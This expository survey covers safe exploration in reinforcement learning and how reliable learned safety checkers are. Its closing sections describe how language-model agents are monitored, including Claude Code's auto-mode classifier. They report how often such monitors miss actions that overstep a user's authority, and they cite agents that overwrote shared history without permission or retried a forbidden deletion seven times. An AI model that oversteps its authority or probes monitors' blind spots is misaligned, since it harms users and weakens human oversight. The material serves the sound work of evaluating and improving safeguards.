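### Costs that change gradually

If a cost can't change abruptly, a measurement in one place is also evidence about the places nearby. The safety margin is the limit minus the cost, ω − c. Suppose a robot measures a margin of 0.8, and its engineers know that the margin falls by at most 0.2 per metre. The next 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 metres are then safe, even though the robot has never been there. The largest possible rate of change, 0.2 per metre here, is called the *Lipschitz constant*.

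The robot can drive to the end of this stretch, measure again and extend it. If the margin really falls by 0.1 per metre, the danger begins at 8 metres. The margin at 4 metres is 0.4, which certifies another 2 metres, and the margin at 6 metres certifies 1 more. The robot keeps getting closer to the danger without reaching it. If its sensor can be wrong by 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from every reading, and it will typically stop at about 7 metres.

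All of this depends on the Lipschitz constant. If the margin can really fall by 0.5 per metre, the danger may begin after 1.6 metres, well within the 4 metres that the robot treats as safe.

### Expanding a safe region with Gaussian processes

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, combines this idea with a Gaussian process. For every state, the Gaussian process predicts the margin and gives a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. In its simplest form, the rule is to accept a state if

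predicted margin − √β × σ ≥ 0,

where β sets the level of caution. With √β = 3, a predicted margin of 0.5 passes if σ is 0.1 but fails if σ is 0.2. The full algorithm also uses the Lipschitz constant to extend the region beyond the states it has already accepted.

Before the agent may enter a state, the state must also be reachable from the region already known to be safe and have a safe way back. Without a safe way back, a rover could roll down into a crater, safely at every step, and never get out. Among the states that meet all the conditions, the algorithm considers those where a good reading would certify new states as safe and visits the one with the greatest uncertainty.

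Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it eventually finds every state that anyone could certify as safe from the same starting region at the chosen accuracy. The theorem assumes a safe starting region, a smooth safety function, and an agent that knows exactly where each action leads.

SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using elevation data from Mars. The rover had to explore an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, without knowing the heights. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety limit was set at 25. In 525 rounds of measurement, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe climb. Without the check for a safe way back, the rover soon got stuck, and a rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe climb.

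The experiment used much less caution than the theorem requires. The theorem sets

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of measurements, B bounds how irregular the safety function is, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and a γ of only 1, β is more than 130,000, so the rule would have to subtract about 363 standard deviations from every prediction. It would accept almost nothing. The researchers used β = 2, which subtracts 1.41 standard deviations. According to the model, a state that only just passes this test has an 8% chance of being unsafe. They explain that they were aiming for safety in each round, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's settings to get exploration that was both safe and useful, and a rover on unknown ground could not do that by trial and error.

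SafeMDP explores without trying to earn a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second stage, in which the agent stops expanding the safe region and maximises its reward inside it. Mapping the whole region wastes time if the best rewards are close by, so the agent uses a test to decide when to stop. The test assumes the lowest plausible rewards inside the safe region and the highest plausible rewards in the uncertain area around it. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the safe region, further expansion cannot increase the reward.

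In another Mars simulation, an agent that fully expanded the safe region before seeking reward earned 49% as much as one that knew all the rewards and hazards from the start. With the stopping test, it earned 78%. A variant that also considers how likely the uncertain states are to be safe earned 81%, but lacks the proof that the final reward is nearly optimal. SafeMDP earned 34%. None of the agents took an unsafe action, though Wachi and Sui also fixed β at 2.

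### Linear costs and a known safe action

Gaussian processes can model many kinds of smooth function, but an agent can extrapolate further if the cost is known to be linear, that is, a weighted sum of known features of the state-action pair. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes this and also that the agent is given one safe action in every state, along with its cost.

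Suppose the warehouse robot knows that cornering at its usual speed causes a jolt of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. Cornering faster by x causes a jolt of 0.2 + gx, where g is unknown. The robot accepts a speed if

0.2 + (estimate of g) × x + β × (uncertainty about g) × x ≤ 0.5.

The known part of the cost needs no safety allowance, so the uncertainty applies only to the difference from the safe action. Suppose the true g is 0.4, β is 1, the measurement noise averages out, and the robot assumes at first that g is at most 1. The table shows what happens if the robot keeps cornering at x = 0.3.

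| Measurements at x = 0.3 | Estimate of g | Uncertainty | Highest accepted x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The true limit is x = 0.75. A real agent would reach it sooner by trying higher speeds as soon as the rule allowed them.

Amani and colleagues prove that their algorithm respects the limit at every step with high probability. They also bound its *regret*, which is how much less reward it earns in total than the best safe policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than

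κ √(d³H³T),

where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the total number of steps and κ depends on the safety constraint. If T is four times as large, the bound only doubles, so the average loss per step halves. The best algorithms without safety constraints have nearly the same bound. The proof requires the rewards and the transition probabilities to be linear in the features too.

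The method also needs intermediate actions. If the robot can only corner at its usual speed or at x = 0.6, it never tries the faster turn. That turn is safe, with a jolt of 0.44, but at the start the rule has to allow for a jolt of 0.8. Since the robot can't collect measurements at speeds in between, it never learns that the jolt is smaller. The theory rules this case out by assuming that the available actions include every action on the straight line between the safe action and any other.

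If the robot knows that its usual speed is safe but not how large the jolt is, it has to measure the jolt first. Amani and colleagues show that this takes between 16 log K / gap² and 64 log K / gap² repetitions, where K is the number of episodes and the gap is the difference between the safe action's cost and the limit. With 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.3, the robot needs between about 1,600 and 6,600 repetitions. With a gap of 0.1, it needs at least 14,700, more than the number of episodes.

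### Accepting some violations

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the assumption of a known safe action. Some safe action must exist in every state, but the agent has to find it. Since this makes violations unavoidable, their algorithm explores boldly at first in order to have fewer violations later. It picks the action with the highest value of

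estimated future reward − Z × (lowest plausible cost − limit),

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. An action is therefore penalised only if even its lowest plausible cost is over the limit. As with action elimination in *Zork*, this is the opposite of what a cautious checker does. The weight Z is at least 1 in the first episode, 2 in the second and so on, so the agent becomes less and less willing to take actions that it expects to break the limit.

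Wei and colleagues add up how far each step exceeds the limit, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. For linear costs, they prove that this total grows at most in proportion to H√(dK), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes multiplies this bound by ten, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls to a tenth. They also prove that every algorithm has a total violation of at least the order of √(HK) in some environment, so no algorithm can guarantee slower growth with K.

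The test used a simulated frozen lake, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent slips sideways on 10% of its moves. Over 1,000 episodes, the algorithm earned about as much reward as an agent without constraints and had a much lower safety cost. This approach suits simulations and systems where a violation does little harm, unlike the valve example, where a violation would burst the pipe.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

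The methods described so far need a sensor that measures the cost. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses answers from a person instead. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not fall down the stairs, run over cables or suck up its owner's belongings. The owner can easily say whether an action is safe but would find it hard to rate on a scale, and doesn't want to watch the robot all day. The robot therefore saves its questions until the end of an episode.

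SABRE avoids the impossibility argument by letting the agent ask about any action in a state it has seen, including actions it didn't take. The agent can stop at the top of the stairs and learn that driving over the edge is unsafe by asking about it later.

Yes-or-no answers carry less information than measurements. Suppose the warehouse robot's owner has labelled cornering speeds up to 3 as safe and speeds of 7 or more as unsafe, and that every speed below some unknown threshold is safe. Any threshold between 3 and 7 fits these labels. Further labels below 3 or above 7 would not narrow this range.

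Now suppose that a sensor measured a safety margin of 2 at speed 3 and −2 at speed 7, each accurate to within 0.2, and that the margin falls linearly with speed. The margin must reach zero between 4.8 and 5.2, a gap a tenth as wide as the one from 3 to 7. The robot doesn't need the unsafe measurement. Margins of 4 at speed 1 and 2 at speed 3, with the same accuracy, put the threshold between 4.5 and 5.75.

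With labels, the robot has to ask about speeds inside the gap. If the owner says that 5 is safe, the gap shrinks to between 5 and 7. Ten questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining gap, would narrow the gap's width from 4 to 0.004.

SABRE applies this to more complicated safety functions. The designer first chooses a class of candidates, such as all functions with a single threshold. The candidates that agree with every label so far form the *version space*. The *region of disagreement* contains the state-action pairs that some of these candidates rate as safe and others as unsafe. Outside this region all remaining candidates agree, so if one of them is correct, the robot already knows the answer. The algorithm works as follows:

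1. Find the policies that take only actions rated safe by every remaining candidate. A policy that the designer already knows to be safe always belongs to this set.
2. Give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm an artificial reward for reaching states where the safety of at least one action is in dispute. It may use only policies from step 1.
3. Run the resulting policy for a number of episodes. Then ask about every disputed action in the states it visited, and discard the candidates that the answers contradict.
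4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1 with the smaller version space.
5. After H such rounds, where H is the number of steps in an episode, train on the real reward, again using only policies that every remaining candidate rates as safe.

The rounds are necessary because a robot may have to learn that it can safely go through a door before it can see what is on the other side. Each round establishes the safety of one more step along every safe route.

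In a simpler method, the robot would pursue the real reward from the start, switch to the known safe policy whenever it is unsure, and ask about those cases later. Bennett and colleagues point out that the region of disagreement may then shrink slowly, because the robot may rarely visit the states where an answer would help.

### What the SABRE theorem guarantees

Under its assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action. This is certain, not just highly probable, because every action it takes is one that all remaining candidates rate as safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy also earns within ε of the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the bounds are

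- episodes: H⁴ D log(1/δ) / ε + H d_Π × n
- labels: A H² D log(1/δ) log(1/ε),

where D = d_Π × d_θ² × d_VC and A is the number of actions. The other symbols are:

- d_VC, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of candidates is.
- d_θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how large the region of disagreement can be when all remaining candidates are nearly correct.
- d_Π is roughly the number of policies needed to cover everywhere that a safe policy might go.
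- n is the number of episodes that the ordinary learning algorithm needs to get within ε/H² of the best result.

The number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of episodes. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first term for episodes ten times as large but only doubles the number of labels. Doubling the episode length makes the first term 16 times as large and the number of labels four times as large.

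Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulation with five steps per episode and four actions. The agent could learn about safety quickly on a path with low rewards or slowly on one with high rewards. SABRE took the low-reward path first. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions and queried roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and its final policy was close to the best possible. An agent trained without safety constraints reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning.

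### When SABRE's assumptions fail

The guarantee requires the true safety function to be among the candidates. Suppose the robot's cargo rattles dangerously at speeds between 4 and 4.5 but is safe at all other speeds up to 6.5. The owner has labelled 3 and 6 as safe and 7 as unsafe. Every single-threshold candidate that fits these labels rates 4.2 as safe. Because the candidates agree, the robot drives at 4.2 without asking the owner and breaks the glass. A wrong label has the same effect. If the real threshold is 5 and the owner mistakenly labels 6 as safe, the robot will accept the unsafe speed of 5.5. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on this assumption a major limitation.

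A larger class of functions is more likely to contain the true one, but its functions also disagree about more cases. If any pattern of safe and unsafe speeds is possible, a label for one speed gives no information about the others, and the robot has to ask about every pair. SABRE's experiment used linear functions, whose region of disagreement can be found by solving linear programs. With neural networks, many different functions fit the same labels, and no program can check them all. A small ensemble, like the one in Dyna-SAuR, is a practical substitute, but it loses SABRE's guarantee because its members can share an error.

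SABRE also needs a policy that is safe wherever the robot might be. Standing still can work for a vacuum cleaner but not for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway, where an expert could take over instead. The person labelling actions must mark an action as unsafe if it leads to a state the robot cannot recover from, even when the action itself does no harm.

The third assumption is that the ordinary learning algorithm provably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward. The experiment used PPO, a popular algorithm without this guarantee. This matters less for safety, because SABRE still restricts PPO to policies that every remaining candidate rates as safe. But if PPO fails to reach the disputed states, the robot won't ask about them and may miss a better safe policy.

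Algorithms with the required proof can have very large bounds on the number of training episodes. For the type of environment in the experiment, Bennett and colleagues give a bound for one such algorithm that includes the factor H⁹S⁹A⁴/ε², where S is the number of hidden states. With H = 5, S = 21 and A = 4, this factor alone is about 4 × 10²⁰ / ε². PPO succeeded with 7,000 episodes. An upper bound this large is not a useful estimate of how long training will take.

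### Asking for help during the task

A person who is available while the agent acts can take the place of a known safe policy. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent never measures how risky an action is, and nobody resets it after a mistake. For this to work, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be almost as safe as copying what the mentor would do in the current one.

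The goal is also stricter than in most learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. That isn't enough when a single mistake is fatal, because small risks add up over many steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's *total* risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps.

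They first prove that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, any agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. Similarity between situations doesn't prevent this, because the mentor's behaviour may be too complicated to learn from a limited number of questions.

Safe learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be varied enough that an opponent can't keep choosing exactly the ones the agent finds hardest. The agent's total risk beyond the mentor's and the rate at which it asks the mentor questions then both approach zero. But if the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, the theorem allows the agent to do so in 5% of runs too.

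## How far can a learned checker's error rate be trusted?

Almost all of a checker's alarms can be false even if it is 99% accurate. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is unsafe, and the checker misjudges 1% of the unsafe pairs and 1% of the safe ones. A million steps then include 100 unsafe pairs and 999,900 safe ones. The checker misses 1 violation, catches 99 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

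The share of a checker's alarms that are real depends on how common violations are, and violations can be far more common in a test set than in real use. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards. Their best checker caught about 98% of these but also refused 16.1% of the safe actions, so about 55% of its alarms were real. If only one action in 10,000 were a hazard, the same error rates would reduce that share to 0.06%.

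### How many test examples a low miss rate requires

If a checker's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent unsafe examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. A perfect score on n examples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 3/n.

| Unsafe examples, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
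| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If one step in 10,000 is unsafe, collecting 30,000 unsafe examples takes 300 million steps, or almost a year at ten steps per second. If the checker misses one of n unsafe examples, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n. Engineers can create unsafe examples on purpose, but the bound then applies only to violations like the ones they created.

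The examples also have to be independent. A hundred video frames of the same near-collision provide little more information than one frame. Mootz and colleagues therefore took only one hazard from each recorded episode when they set their thresholds, which left them with 598 hazards.

Small test sets can make error rates look more precise than they are. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a filter for requests to language models, has a reported false-alarm rate of 0.42% (1 of 238 harmless requests) and a miss rate of 1.51% (6 of 397 harmful ones). With 95% confidence, the true rates could be as high as 2% and 3%.

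### How the policy changes the error rate

The policy determines which state-action pairs the checker evaluates, so a change in the policy can change the error rate even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a warehouse robot's checker misses 1% of unsafe turns on a dry floor and 30% on a wet one. If 2% of the unsafe turns in the test data were on a wet floor, the measured miss rate is about 1.6%. If the robot then learns a faster route through the loading dock, where rain blows in, and half of its unsafe turns are now on a wet floor, the miss rate rises to 15.5%.

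*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a shift of this kind in a cart-and-pole task. One policy pursues goals, and a safety policy, trained beforehand, takes over when the risk is high. In one failed run, the safety policy took over before the mistake but did not prevent it. The goal-seeking policy had moved towards states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training.

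Training on reward can make a checker's misses more frequent. The agent earns nothing from an unsafe shortcut that the checker blocks, but one that the checker misses may earn more than any safe route, so the agent learns to take it more often. In *Road Runner*, for example, an agent found a corner that its Blocker did not recognise as dangerous.

The same thing can happen within a single decision if the agent compares many candidate actions. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe but accepted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one such action is available is

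1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 1% for 10 candidates, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An agent that picks an accepted action at random still has only a 0.1% chance of picking an unsafe one. If unsafe actions are always the fastest and the agent picks the fastest accepted action, its chance is 63%. In practice, similar actions tend to share the same error. If the 1,000 candidates were really 10 groups of near-identical actions, the chance would be only 1%.

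Engineers who choose between whole policies face the same bias. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose 20 policies each break the limit in 5% of runs, and engineers test each one on 100 runs. Each policy has a 3.7% chance of breaking the limit in at most one run, but there is a 53% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs would usually reveal the mistake.

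Prinster and colleagues instead limit how far the new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. If the new policy is never more than β times as likely as the safe one to take any action, its violation rate is at most β times as high. For example, if the safe policy violates the limit 0.5% of the time and β = 4, the new policy violates it at most 2% of the time. This simple bound assumes that both policies face the same situations. For a robot, that is true only of a single decision, because its actions affect the situations it faces next.

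Their method chooses β using data recorded under the safe policy. It starts with cautious values and increases β while the estimated risk, plus an allowance for error, stays within the user's tolerance. They tested it on tasks such as medical question answering and the design of biological molecules. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the method controls risk only in expectation, so the risk in a particular deployment may exceed the tolerance.

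### Error rates before and after a shift

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a checker's false-alarm rate changes when the model underneath it is updated. Their checkers were linear classifiers that flagged harmful prompts based on a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the checker. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

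The AUROC, a common summary of accuracy, hardly reflected these changes: it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, it stays the same if they all shift by an equal amount. In the invented example below, the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed around 0 and those of harmful prompts around 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33.

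| Change in every score | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.4% |
| +1.3 | 15% | under 0.01% |
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 8.5% |

Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold. This brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the nine cases of their first phase. Checking the miss rate still requires labelled harmful prompts.

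Misses can also rise while false alarms stay almost the same, so an operator who tracks only complaints about needless blocks would barely notice the change. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for detecting harmful text. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On a benchmark of attacks against agents that use software tools, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%.

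A learned checker can score well in validation and much worse once the data shifts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data, but 0.448 on the shifted test data.

### Rejecting unfamiliar situations

One remedy is to treat anything unlike the training data as unsafe. UNISafe, the filter by Seo and colleagues, does this when disagreement within an ensemble exceeds a threshold. They tested it on a simulated car whose training data contained only safe runs, so every failure was unfamiliar. With their calibrated threshold, the filter rejected 7% of safe states and missed 5% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced false alarms to 2% but increased misses to 57%. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 15% false alarms and 4% misses.

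The filter's threshold was calibrated on familiar data alone, because by definition there were no examples of unfamiliar behaviour. The statistical guarantee therefore limits how often the filter treats familiar behaviour as unfamiliar, but not how many dangers it misses.

In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The last filter in the table uses a simpler measure of disagreement that does not distinguish a lack of data from ordinary randomness.

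| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong in familiar situations, where nothing triggers the filter to intervene. The slippery-floor experiment by Cao and Bansal showed that the models in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction in unfamiliar situations.

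Many unfamiliar things are harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) gives the examples of a person walking past in the background and screws left on a work surface. Its method uses a vision-language model to check whether each anomaly is a real failure. This second check removed some false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

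A monitor can also look for a change across many inputs instead of judging each one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a monitor on 800 shifted streams of text, and it eventually raised an alarm on all of them. Only 694 counted as valid detections. The rest were excluded mostly because the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a shift. For the slowest combination of classifier and shift, detection took 94 steps on average, which is too late if one of the first few errors is a crash. An alarm also doesn't show whether the shift has increased misses, false alarms or neither.

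### Pessimistic estimates

An agent that learns from recorded data can use pessimistic estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not cover. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* trains a network to generate state-action pairs, including some unlike the recorded ones. A classifier picks out the unsafe pairs, and a second test marks a pair as unfamiliar if the network reconstructs it poorly. Training then raises the estimated cost of both groups and lowers their estimated reward, which discourages the agent from choosing them.

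On nine simulated tasks, the resulting agents had an average cost of 0.08, where 1 is the limit, and an average reward of 0.72. Agents that imitated only the safe recordings had an average cost of 0.81 and an average reward of 0.56. The method also kept costs within the limit on three driving tasks when trained on a quarter of the data, while imitation did not.

In a navigation task, more caution reduced both the reward and the cost. Labelling pairs as unsafe only one step before a violation gave a reward of 0.97 and a cost of 4.50. Looking 14 steps ahead gave a reward of 0.86 and a cost of 0.46, and looking 24 steps ahead gave 0.31 and 0.13. The results do not include the classifier's miss or false-alarm rates, so they show that the whole method worked in simulation but not how reliable the classifier was. The method can also penalise only the kinds of pair that its network generates, and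 the agent may find others.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) estimates a policy's total cost with an ensemble of networks. It explains that errors in the estimated reward do no harm if they leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but underestimating the cost can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. The method therefore judges a policy by the ensemble's upper confidence bound on its cost, which also rules out some safe policies.

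Pessimism worked less well without a measure of unfamiliarity. In the block task, Seo and colleagues tried two methods that only penalised optimistic estimates. These methods failed in 33% and 41% of trials, compared with 30% for the ordinary latent safety filter.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration uses known unsafe examples to set a checker's threshold so that its expected miss rate stays below a target δ. Feldman and colleagues used it with 25 unsafe drone states. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples, which is 49 for a target of 2% and 9,999 for a target of 0.01%. The guarantee holds however poor the checker is, but a poor checker has to refuse more safe actions to meet it. The table shows how many safe actions two of the filters by Mootz and colleagues refused.

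| Target miss rate | World model's own encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The target covers all hazards together, so the filter with the world model's own encoder could meet it and still miss a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused.

A target of 0.01% needs 9,999 examples, a third of the 30,000 in the earlier calculation, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that it applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They propose a stricter version that holds with high probability. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of the true miss rate for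 a single calibration set. With 9,999 unsafe examples and a threshold that catches them all, the true miss rate is above 0.01% for 37% of possible sets and above 0.03% for 5% of them, which matches the 3/n rule.

Both calculations assume that new violations resemble the old ones. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint probability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that the condition is hard to verify and often false in practice. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so their guarantee does not cover the actions a planner proposes.

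Changing a safety filter's threshold can make its calibration data unrepresentative, because the threshold affects when the learned safety policy takes over and therefore which states the system visits. Tabbara and colleagues address this in two stages. They first record runs with a provisional threshold and use them to calibrate a better one. They then fix the final policy, run it from new starting states and calculate a guarantee from those runs. The guarantee covers the policy as it will operate, provided that the distribution of starting states and the environment stay the same.

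Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* compares each safety prediction with a value calculated from the next observation. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates its permitted error rate:

new rate = old rate + λ × (target − error),

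where the error is 1 or 0. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the permitted rate by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance at one error in five steps. Starting from a permitted rate of 0.2, the share of errors over 600 steps is guaranteed to be within 2.8 percentage points of 20%.

In a simulation with about 600 steps per run, a car with a fixed threshold spent an average of 1.2 steps in states that the filter rated unsafe, or 4.8 when random disturbances affected the steering. With the adaptive threshold, the averages were 0 and 1.7. These counts depend on the learned safety values, so they leave out dangerous states that the value network wrongly rates as safe. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, so the errors could all occur at the one corner where they cause a crash.

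### Retraining on new data

Retraining can improve a checker if the new data resemble the situations where it will be used. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains detectors of robot failures on altered images and instructions, and uses altered data to set their thresholds. Under controlled shifts, the detectors caught failures more reliably than detectors trained and calibrated without the alterations, and the gains were largest when both training and calibration used altered data.

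Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, first try a repair that takes fewer resources than retraining the safety classifier. They train a small additional model to estimate, from the classifier's internal activations, which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong, and they reverse those. In the best of six combinations of classifier and dataset, this caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. They retrain the classifier only if the repair does not succeed with a fixed number of labels.

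Data from normal operation reveal only some of a checker's errors. When a filter blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so false alarms go unnoticed unless a person reviews them. Missed violations may show up as accidents, but they are too rare to find by random checks. In the example with one unsafe pair in 10,000 and a 1% miss rate, a person would have to review about a million accepted actions to find one. If engineers add that violation to the training data, they need new unsafe examples to test the retrained checker.

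## How are the actions of language-model agents checked?

For a language-model agent, the state consists of the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the current condition of the files and accounts it can access. The action is the next call to a software tool, such as one to edit a file, run a command or issue a refund.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy the folder /home/ana/report, and the agent proposes to delete results_old.csv. The agent may write only inside that folder and must not delete anything Ana still needs.

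The folder limit is an explicit constraint. A program works out the file's full location and checks whether the folder contains it. It needs the full location because a path such as /home/ana/report/../payroll.csv starts with the folder's path but leads to a file outside the folder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write only to the folder where the user started it and to that folder's subfolders.

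The limit on deletion is implicit. The file may be a leftover that a script can recreate in a minute or the only copy of last year's measurements. Its name, its age and Ana's messages are clues, but no formula reliably determines from them whether the file is safe to delete.

A rule in code also holds no matter how often the agent tries to break it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which a program refused certain destructive requests. One agent attempted a forbidden deletion seven times, and the program refused each time, whichever credential the agent used.

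Current systems therefore use rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that makes most of these decisions automatically. It handles each action in up to three steps:

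1. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any that would allow arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command.
2. A second rule allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

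The classifier Anthropic describes is a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written instructions. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or running code from an unknown source, and list exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares as a requirement. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action, since an action can serve the user's goal and still go beyond what the user agreed to.

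The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

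If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell, with the results removed, whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, following instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the same model reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. If it still rejects the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to the user, or ends the program if no user is present.

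This resembles the acceptance-rejection method, except that the agent knows why its last proposal failed, so its next one can be better.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured missed violations on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

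| Stage | False alarms, real actions | Missed, real actions | Missed, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage flagged, so it can withdraw alarms but not add any. It reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also withdraws some correct alarms.

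The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate for such actions is about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come only from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might respond by overwriting the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

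In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode for this weakness. They wrote 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. The agent took 253 actions across its sessions. Besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in this study, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

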